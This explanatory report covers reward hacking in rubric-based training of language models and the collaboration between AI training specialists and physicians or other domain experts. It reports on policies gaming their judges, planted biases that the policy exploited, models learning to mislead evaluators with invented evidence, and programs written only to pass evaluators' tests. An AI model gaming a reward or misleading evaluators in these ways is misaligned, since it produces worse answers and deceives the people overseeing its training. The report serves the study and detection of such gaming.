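Checking the judges before training would have ranked the two correctly but understated the risk of the model exploiting the reward. The team compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On a standard measure of agreement, the weak judge scored only three to seven points below the panel members, and the strong judge scored about the same as they did.

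Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. This helps explain how a small gap in accuracy can matter so much. Suppose a judge passes 20% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, at random. The average difference in reward between good and bad answers shrinks to 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 of what it would be with an error-free judge. Good answers still earn more on average, so the policy mostly just learns more slowly. An error that depends on some feature of the answer is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. In one controlled arithmetic experiment in the review, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word reduced the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When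 a flaw of this kind worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

The wrong credits at Scale AI followed patterns that a policy could learn. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of them with the help of language models:

- in 36%, the judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts, as in the bleeding example
- in 35%, it credited something that the answer had left unsaid or unexplained
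- in 29%, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the one the criterion required

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weak one, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. An AI training specialist can recognise such patterns without knowing any medicine and ask the physician to reword the criteria that make these errors likely.

Consulting three leading models at every check is expensive, so the team also tested a signal from the policy itself, the *self-internalization gap*. The specialist gives the policy a prompt and its rubric and has it write ten answers. The policy then assigns a probability to each word of those answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The gap is the average log-probability without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. It is normally negative,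 because an answer written to fit a rubric is less likely when the policy isn't given the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so a specialist watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop earlier. Stopping too late did little harm, though. In the weak-judge medical runs at all three policy sizes, the final policy scored less than two points below the best panel score.

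However, the gap only measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can look good even when the rubric is bad.

### When the rubric rewards worse answers

The medical run with the strong judge had this problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models to 500 prompts. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

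| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had made the answers more complete and nearly three times as long. They also contained more false claims.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including content. Criteria that required a fact, a warning or a style carried about 90% of the weight, while those that required avoiding something, such as an error, carried less than 9%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric writer can list what a good answer contains much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead someone.

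Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they didn't test whether training a policy on rebalanced rubrics would help. Adding a criterion against false statements may not be enough. The rubrics already included some such criteria, and the share that the policy met rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, even as its rating for factual correctness fell.

The 78.4% figure needs some caution because it comes from language-model judges, and no physician confirmed that the untrained model's answers were better. The comparison with experts covered only whether an answer met a given criterion, not which of two answers was better overall. When judging without a rubric, the models were also told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible, but it primed them against the kind of answer that training had produced.

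Using three model families doesn't remove the problem either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. In another study, a policy trained with a reasoning model as its judge learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge researchers used to check it.

Each combination of field and judge also had only one run, and software generated the rubrics from reference answers. Experts might write more balanced ones. But physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, and about 76% of the weight in those still rewards including things. On HealthBench prompts, the panel judging without a rubric also rated the trained model's answers lower overall, though only by 0.24 points. Since all three panel members agreed on the direction of the change, and answers got worse in all four main runs, the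 fault is probably real even if the panel overestimated its size.

The two medical runs show which signals can reveal each fault:

| Signal | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's reward | Rose until near the end | Rose until near the end |
| Panel's reward, using the rubric | Levelled off midway | Rose with the training reward |
| Self-internalization gap | Stopped improving midway | Kept improving |
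| Length of answers | 4.1 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| Overall quality, judged without the rubric | Fell by 2.3 points | Fell by 1.0 point |

A specialist who watched only the rewards and the self-internalization gap would think the run with the strong judge had succeeded. The growing length of the answers is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the reward, because longer answers may be better. Specialists can also have models compare answers without the rubric, which takes little enough compute to do often. If that comparison contradicts the rubric, a physician has to read the answers, decide whether the patient is better off with the longer one, and write the missing criteria.

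### Finding out when exploitation began

Methods for detecting exploitation are hard to test on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows when the exploitation began or how good the answers were. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by deliberately building a flaw into the reward. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The team can then plot the reward with and without the bonus.

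They planted four biases, one at a time: toward particular words, a warm and well-wishing tone, self-praise, and a fixed layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on health questions and again on general instructions. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had created a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

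| Planted bias | Health questions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Step 68 | Never exploited |
| Particular words | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| Fixed layout | Never exploited | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | Step 478 |

The policy never exploited two of the biases during the run, probably because it hardly ever wrote a warm closing to a general instruction or used the fixed layout for a health question, which left GRPO almost nothing to reinforce. Wang and colleagues think the policy might have found these biases with more training.

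The timing in the other six runs seems to depend on how the feature relates to good work. In the first 60 steps, the features that the policy exploited early were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. Self-praise was less common in good answers, so learning the task may at first have discouraged it. This is only six runs, but it suggests that a few hundred clean steps aren't enough for a specialist to conclude that a judge is sound. Late exploitation did the most damage on the health questions. Without a planted bias, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bias for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

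Wang and colleagues then built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for searching training logs. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to how much of each score was bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed what had changed, counted how often the suspicious feature appeared and narrowed down when it had become common. The agent flagged all six exploited runs, and the better of its two versions estimated when exploitation began with an average error of 20 steps, at a cost of about five cents a run. Exploitation is easier to see as a change over time than in any single answer, and two simpler monitors that examined samples from 16 steps, one step at a time, each missed three of the six runs.

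The policy exploited the judge in every run in this test, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a run without exploitation. The agent also didn't always identify the right flaw. In the run where the judge was biased toward a warm tone, the agent raised the alarm at about the right time but described the problem as padding with commentary. A specialist who acted on that description might have corrected the wrong thing.

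The planted biases also left marks that software can count, such as a repeated phrase or layout. Wang and colleagues say that people may need to audit subtler exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report a similar weakness in a detector for coding agents. On a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, it scored 0.63 overall but between 0 and 0.4 on exploits that depended on the meaning of the code. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family. Both of these 2026 experiments did too, so other models may behave differently.

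### Wrong answers that persuade

An expert who reads the answers can catch plausible but wrong content, unless training has also made the errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five recruits, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

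After reinforcement learning, the models were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators approved of their work more often. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The evaluators' comments suggested how the wrong answers persuaded them. The arguments contained invented or selectively quoted evidence and subtle causal errors, and were consistent but untrue. The faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

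*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts serious doubt on the main experiment in the paper it examines, which had become a standard reference for the idea that human feedback can teach a model to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

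Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the exploitation disappeared. With the shortened stories, the newer policy learned little but didn't exploit the reward either, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often lack the full text too.

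So the 2024 experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that it can happen and say it already has in products trained on users' reactions, a risk that became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-4o release of April 2025. Whatever led the model in the experiment to write such persuasive answers, evaluators who had three minutes and access to the story still accepted most of the wrong ones.

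The flaw that Chandna and colleagues found could easily recur in professional work. If a judge receives a summary of a patient's case but not the test results, it can't distinguish an accurate account of the results from an invented one, and training may favour whichever sounds more authoritative. A training specialist can check what text reaches the policy and the judge, including whether the software has cut any of it off. The physician has to say what information is needed to assess the answer.

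The domain expert needs the same information herself, and enough time to check an answer's claims. With a random sample, she would spend much of that time on answers with nothing wrong, so the specialist can pick out the answers most likely to show exploitation. These include answers that score well when graded with the rubric and badly without it, and answers to prompts where answer length has grown most. Exploitation shows up as a change during the run, so she should see answers from early, middle and late in it, without knowing which are which. She should also judge them before looking at the rubric, or she may check only what it lists.

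The physician's checking habits could also become a weakness. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues found in a pilot that people wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests. The policy learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still wrong. If a physician always checks the dose and the warning signs, and the team uses her verdicts in the reward, the policy could learn to get those right and little else.

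## When must training pause and return to the experts?

A physician can read only a small fraction of the answers a policy writes in training. In one experiment described below, the policy wrote 64 answers at every step. At ten minutes per answer, grading one step would take her more than ten hours, and grading a run of 600 steps would take about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. An automatic proxy therefore has to score almost every answer, and the team has to work out how long it can rely on that proxy before quality starts to fall.

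### Where quality peaks

The standard measurements of over-optimisation come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The team needed more human judgments than it could afford, so it used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When the team then trained policies to score well on the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

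They measured how far training had gone by *d*, the distance between the policy and its starting point. (Technically, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers.) For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where α reflects how useful the proxy is and β how quickly its usefulness fades as the policy moves away from its starting point. The gain peaks when ln *d* = α/β − 1. If α is four times β, the peak comes at a distance of about 20. If a sturdier proxy lowers β by a fifth, the peak moves out to about 55 and is more than twice as high. Larger reward models had a lower β. More comparisons also helped, although proxies that learned from fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing.

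A specialist can't use this formula to find the peak in a real run, because estimating α and β takes many gold scores. A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings.

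Buying more labels before training also has diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases that gain by only about 41%. But the theory assumes that the team chooses the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover feedback on what the policy has started to write during training.

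Rubric rewards produce the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge score its answers every 20 steps. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The drop was much larger in a similar run on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

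As a remedy, the team left a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. This barely changed the peak but made the later decline smaller. In the science run, leaving out half the criteria reduced the decline from 21.5 points to 16.4. Stopping late therefore does less harm, but the team still has to stop training.

No fixed step for pausing is safe for every run, because exploitation began at widely different steps depending on the type of planted bias in experiments by Wang and colleagues. *SimHack* (2026) simulates training beforehand to predict when detectable exploitation will begin, with a median error of 11.3%. If exploitation begins at step 240, an error of that size would be about 27 steps. That is accurate enough to help a specialist schedule the physician's time, but not to replace the physician's check.

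### Train, check, update

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way of returning to the expert during training. In one setting, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and in the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment in a research project on AI alignment. The proxy was a judge built from the same model as the one being trained. A stronger language model stood in for the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans.

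The main version of the procedure keeps the expert's guidance in the judge's instructions:

1. The policy writes new answers. The expert grades a sample of them, giving written reasons and a score out of 100.
2. The expert writes a rubric from ten graded answers, in 10 or 20 alternative versions. The team keeps the three versions whose scores agree best with the expert's on 800 to 960 other answers, and averages them to form the proxy reward.
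3. The policy trains on this reward for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 new answers.
5. If the expert's average score has fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last check, training continues for another 50 steps. Otherwise it stops, and the team returns to step 1 to update the rubric.

In another version, the team fine-tunes the judge on the expert's grading. The expert must grade far more answers for this. The smallest set-up used 3,000 graded answers before training and another 1,500 for each update. The updates came at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for a decline.

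Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 samples, to find the most that training could achieve. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No updates, with expert checks to find the peak | 8% | 39% |
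| Rubrics in the judge's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Graded examples for each task in the instructions | About 35%, with around 5,000 samples | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning, smaller set-up | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger set-up | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For the research plans, the rubrics did no better than a judge that used the expert's grading instructions without updates. They helped with the stories, but almost all the benefit came by the first update. With later rubrics, the policy soon earned nearly the maximum reward while the expert's score stayed flat or fell. Ye and Benton suggest that once the policy has learned to satisfy a judge, new instructions can't change the judge's verdicts enough.

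Agreement between the judge and the expert helped in choosing between rubrics, but it couldn't replace the checks. In some later rounds, the judge's scores still correlated with the expert's even though training on the judge's scores made the stories worse.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed the expert's written reasons. A proxy that learned only from scores began to over-optimise within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the largest set-up. A proxy that learned only from the criticism did as well as one that also saw the scores. If this holds for people, a physician who is teaching the proxy should spend her time explaining what is wrong with an answer rather than deciding whether to score it 71 or 74. The checks for decline would still need her scores or comparisons.

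Ye and Benton tried using the expert's feedback on the answers that the proxy graded least consistently, and on those where proxy and expert disagreed most. Neither choice made the proxy agree better with the expert than a random choice did. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the opposite in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their system requested comparisons of answers for which the reward model's ranking was least certain, and updated the reward model and the policy continuously. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary training on 200,000.

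The two results are compatible. Continuous updating accounts for part of DeepMind's improvement, and DeepMind's reward model learned from thousands of chosen comparisons. Ye and Benton tested selection only for rubrics and examples, which can take in five or ten answers at a time. Two rubrics written from the same answers differed more than rubrics written from answers selected by different methods. A team writing a rubric can therefore skip elaborate selection, while a team collecting thousands of comparisons should probably try it.

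The main weakness of Ye and Benton's evidence is that Claude Opus stood in for the human expert. Opus doesn't get tired, cost hundreds of dollars an hour or argue with a colleague. Its scores for the same story varied by four or five points, but a physician's standards can also shift over weeks, and two physicians can want different answers. Opus's reasoning may also be easier for another language model to imitate than a physician's. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs for each method. Gao, Aouad, Yang, Asghari and their colleagues also used models in place of people, so the shape of the curves is better established than the number of human hours a team would need.

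### What 500 hours of expert time buys

The rubric method used about 3,000 expert samples for the stories. At ten minutes each, they would take 500 hours, or $250,000 at the $500 an hour that an oncologist's labelling can cost. Reading a long answer and writing a useful criticism of it would probably take more than ten minutes.

Ye and Benton say they used most of their samples to track decline and choose between proxies. The table gives one plausible split based on their settings. It assumes that there are four rounds of rubrics and that the later rounds reuse verdicts from the checks to choose between versions.

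| Purpose | Expert samples | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching: ten answers for each of four rubrics | 40 | 7 |
| Choosing between versions of the rubric | 800 | 133 |
| Checking for decline: 21 checks of 100 answers | 2,100 | 350 |
| Total | 2,940 | 490 |

Teaching the proxy takes about seven hours, and checking it takes 350. With fine-tuning, teaching takes more time than checking. If 3,000 samples are one-fiftieth of what direct training needs, then one-twentieth is about 7,500, enough for the first 3,000 and three updates of 1,500. Those samples would take 1,250 hours of teaching. For two and a half times the hours, the stories gained about 31 points instead of 14. A team with only 500 hours could cover the first batch of fine-tuning but no updates or checks.

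The specialist should decide how to divide the teaching hours, because the choice between a rubric and fine-tuning depends on how the proxy learns. The physician should decide what the feedback covers and which faults matter most. She should also say how large a decline would matter to patients, so that the specialist can calculate how many answers she has to grade in each check to detect it. Suppose her scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 100 scores will typically be off by about 1 point, and the difference between two such averages by about 1.4. A check of this size would usually reveal a fall of 4 points but could easily miss a fall of 1. To measure the difference twice as precisely, she would have to grade 400 answers instead of 100, which would take 67 hours instead of 17.

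Checking every 100 steps instead of every 50 would save about 175 hours, but the policy could get worse for longer before anyone noticed. A stronger judge can catch some of these declines between checks. The one that Yang and colleagues used costs at least 20 times as much as their training judge, which makes it too expensive to score every answer but still far less expensive than a physician. The specialist could run such a judge every 20 steps and call the physician early if the policy's score drops. She would still need some scheduled checks by the physician, because a stronger judge that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

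### When to stop

A team that adopts Ye and Benton's threshold of one standard deviation has to specify which standard deviation it means. If it means the 10-point spread of individual scores in the example above, quality could fall by almost 10 points, more than half the gain available for the research plans, before training stopped. If it means the 1.4-point uncertainty in the difference between two averages, training would stop at about one check in six even if quality had not changed.

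A team can reduce false alarms by waiting for several declines in a row. *EvalStop* (2026) applies this rule to an outside evaluation and keeps the best version of the policy from before the declines. In a simulation, it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs early. Waiting sacrifices little quality because the team can go back to the saved version, but if a physician does the outside evaluation, each extra check takes another 17 hours.

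An average can also hide a rare but serious error. If one answer in a hundred recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, a random check of 100 answers has a 37% chance of including no such answer. The physician should therefore list the errors that stop training even if the average is rising. The specialist can also search for answers likely to contain these errors and send them to her, but should leave their scores out of the average, because averages are comparable between checks only if the samples are random.

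The average might also fall because the physician's standards have become stricter, rather than because the policy has got worse. Mixing 20 answers from an earlier check into each new check, without telling her which they are, would show whether she now scores the same answers lower. This adds a little over three hours to a check.

### Where to resume

After a decline, the team can update the proxy and continue with the current policy, or go back to an earlier one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these options over four rounds of training, using small models and another simulated expert. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable. Policies that had over-optimised badly were hard to correct even with a better reward model. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far also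 helped, so the physician's old verdicts are worth keeping.

The improvement slowed after about three rounds. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds as much as going from one to two, but takes twice as many new rounds of expert feedback.

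Restarting uses more computing but no more expert time. Ye and Benton trained new story-writing policies from the beginning and recovered the full gain with proxies from the second and third rounds of fine-tuning, but not with the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's answers. Continuing from the current policy also worked well with the fine-tuned proxies, probably because they stayed reliable long enough to prevent serious damage. A specialist could continue after a small decline and restart after a large one.

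A repaired reward can fail again if training goes on too long. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), one repaired reward worked at first in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, but performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had covered. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair. If the physician's corrections to the warfarin rubric are based on 300 steps of training, the specialist shouldn't train the model on it for 1,000 steps without asking her to look again.

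## How do the two groups work together, and where does the handover fail?

A specialist can ask the physician to look at the model again only if the physician is still available and willing. That depends largely on her working arrangement with the team. She might work for the same organisation, sit on the developer's panel, or take paid tasks through a company that supplies training data. These arrangements differ in how much of the model she sees and whether anyone has to listen to her.

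### Experts on staff

AI developers rarely have authority over the experts they consult, even when those experts are colleagues. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024), in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, followed a group of AI developers for four years at a large fashion company. The developers built tools for other departments and needed store managers, finance managers and the people who allocate stock to explain how those departments worked, but couldn't order any of them to attend a meeting. Earlier research suggests that complaining to an expert's manager doesn't help either, because the expert sees it as tattling.

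Narayanan and colleagues compared two projects by the same developers, one that drew out the experts' knowledge and one that failed to. In the successful project, it was clear whose job the task was, the task was a central part of that job, and people did it in much the same way. So the developers knew whom to ask, and a few people could tell them most of what they needed.

A hospital clinic that adjusts warfarin doses all day would probably meet these conditions. Advice on back pain would not, because general practitioners, pharmacists and physiotherapists all give it, each in their own way and alongside other work. A training specialist who consulted only one of them could mistake a personal habit for standard practice. Narayanan and colleagues compared only two projects, so they can't show which condition mattered most.

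Even when the two groups meet regularly, they may not understand each other. For *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) held ten interviews with three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM, who built models for other parts of the company. Domain experts explained what the data meant and how the model should behave, and the AI team explained what the model was doing. Consultants kept the two sides in touch. But the data scientists did much of their work without the experts seeing it, so the two sides could come to understand things differently between meetings.

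The consultant spent two to three days preparing three slides on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cases a model flags that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The slides helped the other team understand the terms, but not what the figures meant for their business. A physician could have the same trouble if a specialist told her that a judge's recall for dangerous answers was 90%. The specialist would help her more by saying that the judge would miss 100 out of every 1,000 dangerous answers, and by showing her some that it missed.

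Some of IBM's stakeholders were used to software that followed fixed rules. They would insist that one feature of a case should always produce a match, and the AI team had to explain why it didn't. But a physician who asks for a fixed rule may be right. If she says an answer should never recommend ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, she is stating a safety requirement, and explaining how models weigh evidence wouldn't address it. Before assuming that she has misunderstood the model, the AI training specialist should ask her which exceptions she would accept.

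All four people interviewed worked on the AI side, so they described much more of what the other teams didn't understand about models than of what the AI teams didn't understand about the business.

### Panels convened by a developer

A developer without the right experts on its staff can recruit them from outside. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a panel that advised on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The company had a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them contributed over a few months. Some wrote ideal answers or analysed the models' answers, while others rated answers for safety or gave general advice.

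OpenAI's staff kept control of the process. They mapped out the possible harms, began measuring them and then asked outside experts to review the definitions and policies. They then trained the model and measured it again. They also wrote detailed guides to what the model should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations, and used them to teach the model and track its performance. In this outline, OpenAI brings in outside experts only after it has decided what to look for. OpenAI says the clinicians it consulted validated its areas of focus, but approving a list of harms is easier than noticing what it omits.

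The results come from psychiatrists and psychologists, who compared the new GPT-5 model's answers with those of earlier models, and from an automatic evaluation of how often the new and previous versions of GPT-5 followed the guides.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automatic compliance score, previous GPT-5 | Automatic compliance score, new GPT-5 |
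|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The two tests used different baselines, so the more impressive automatic scores don't prove that the automatic evaluation was too generous. The clinicians' ratings are still the better evidence. The automatic evaluation measured compliance with guides that OpenAI had also used in training, and a model can learn to follow a guide that leaves something out. The clinicians could object to an answer for reasons nobody had written down, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

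OpenAI describes the clinicians as writers, raters and advisers, and doesn't say whether they can delay a release. A physician on such a panel may influence thousands of answers without knowing whether the company acted on her most serious objection.

### Contractors hired through data suppliers

Developers also hire experts through companies such as Mercor, a San Francisco start-up. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor screens recruits in AI-run video interviews, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Some recruits then write rubrics for training and evaluating models. They work under strict non-disclosure agreements and say the pay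 is excellent.

When a supplier sits between the developer and the expert, the expert usually receives the developer's requirements as written instructions and returns her answers, ratings or rubrics through the supplier. This works well for clearly defined tasks but less well for unclear ones, because a physician who finds a criterion ambiguous may not be able to ask the person who designed the reward. She may also never see what the policy learned from her rubric, and so have no chance to notice that the rubric rewards long, frightening answers.

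Suppliers have a commercial interest in presenting this as a reliable way to turn professional judgment into training data. The claim is hard to check because secrecy keeps contractors from freely describing their work or comparing experiences with colleagues. Experts may also have to hand over personal data. In April 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that workers had sued Mercor, accusing it of collecting and exposing such data (Bindley, 2026). The lawsuit is only an allegation, but it shows why the terms of their work matter to experts as well as to the developer.

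### Twelve weeks inside one team

Szymanski and colleagues studied a handover much more closely. From June to August 2025, one of the researchers worked alongside the three developers of the chatbot for university teachers. She observed them for 70.8 hours, read their messages, and interviewed them and the teaching consultants who served as the domain experts. Her presence may have influenced the team, but she could record decisions as people made them.

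The developers first hoped to record real consultations between the consultants and teachers at the university. They dropped this idea because recording would have required consent, created extra work and changed conversations that depended on trust. They then staged consultations with four participants, but these produced too little material, and the transcripts needed a lot of cleaning.

Next, the team built a simulator in which a language model played a teacher asking for advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed replies in their own time and produced more than 130 dialogues. An automatic judge rated the simulated teachers' questions as good to excellent, using criteria that a member of the development team had written.

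The developers decided that this was enough for evaluation but not for fine-tuning, so they generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on the experts' dialogues, nearly eight times as many. They were short of time, so they evaluated only the answers of the model trained on the synthetic dialogues, not the dialogues themselves. If the generator had often given advice before asking about the class, for example, the chatbot could have learned to do the same, and nobody would have known where the habit came from.

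A consultant could have caught a common fault by reading a small random sample of the synthetic dialogues. If 5% of the dialogues had contained a serious error, a sample of 50 would have had a 92% chance of including at least one. Reading 50 dialogues at ten minutes each would have taken a little over eight hours.

### Where the workshops went wrong

Consultants revised the evaluation criteria in three workshops of an hour and a half each. Two experts took part, for a total of about nine hours of expert time. The developers explained the project and the automatic judge, and the experts edited draft criteria in a shared document. The experts then saw some of the chatbot's answers beside the judge's ratings, and finally tried the chatbot themselves.

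Several experts were supposed to improve the criteria but kept thinking about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. One said it took her a minute to work out that the language model was evaluating the chatbot while she was evaluating the criteria. In the warfarin case, a physician might object that an answer should have mentioned bleeding, which is a judgment about the chatbot, when the task is to notice that a criterion passes answers that never mention it. AI training specialists make this distinction routinely, but a physician may be new to it.

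The set-up made the second kind of judgment difficult. When experts disagreed with the judge's ratings, they could reword a criterion but couldn't rerun the judge to see whether the new wording worked. Most of their changes were minor, such as clearer descriptions and adjusted scales. One expert asked for a way to edit a criterion and see the rating change. Another wanted to see the criteria before the session, because connecting them to her own work took time.

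Rating whole conversations was tedious for the experts, who had to read each one in full, decide which criteria applied, and give both a rating and a justification. The developers later took over this work, then adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and to their own. After that, agreeing with the judge partly meant agreeing with the developers' idea of what an expert would think.

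They also used the scores to decide which criteria mattered. If nearly every conversation got a perfect score on a criterion, the technical lead took this as a sign that it might be unimportant and looked for one that separated the two models being compared. That makes sense for finding differences between models, but a criterion about protecting a teacher's confidentiality might get perfect scores for months and still matter most when a model fails it. An expert should therefore confirm that a criterion is unimportant before anyone drops it.

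Szymanski and colleagues did not measure whether these shortcuts made the chatbot worse. They observed only one team at one university and did not study the chatbot in use. A company with more money might have paid experts to keep rating, but it might also have been in more of a hurry. Still, the case clearly shows how a series of reasonable decisions can reduce the experts' part in a project that depended on them at the start.

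### Fatigue and ownership

The simulator was convenient for the developers but tiring for the experts. One consultant worked on it for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and could manage only two or three conversations before the problems became repetitive. She started choosing more unusual problems to stay interested. If many experts do the same, the data will under-represent routine questions. The consultant also suggested letting people speak their replies, as they would in a real consultation.

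The consultants' short typed replies left out much of what they know. In a real meeting, they can explain why they are asking a question or change course when a teacher seems upset. The consultants felt that written answers didn't fully convey this reasoning, and most doubted that the chatbot could replace them. Even so, one said she was giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" although it was meant to do her job.

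The experts were willing to take part because they were curious about AI, the team paid them, and they trusted the university. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. The team used the data only in ways the participants had approved, but the experts' material went into data augmentation and fine-tuning, which made it harder to trace to the people who had supplied it. An expert who is glad to help train new consultants may still object if a company sells a chatbot that imitates her.

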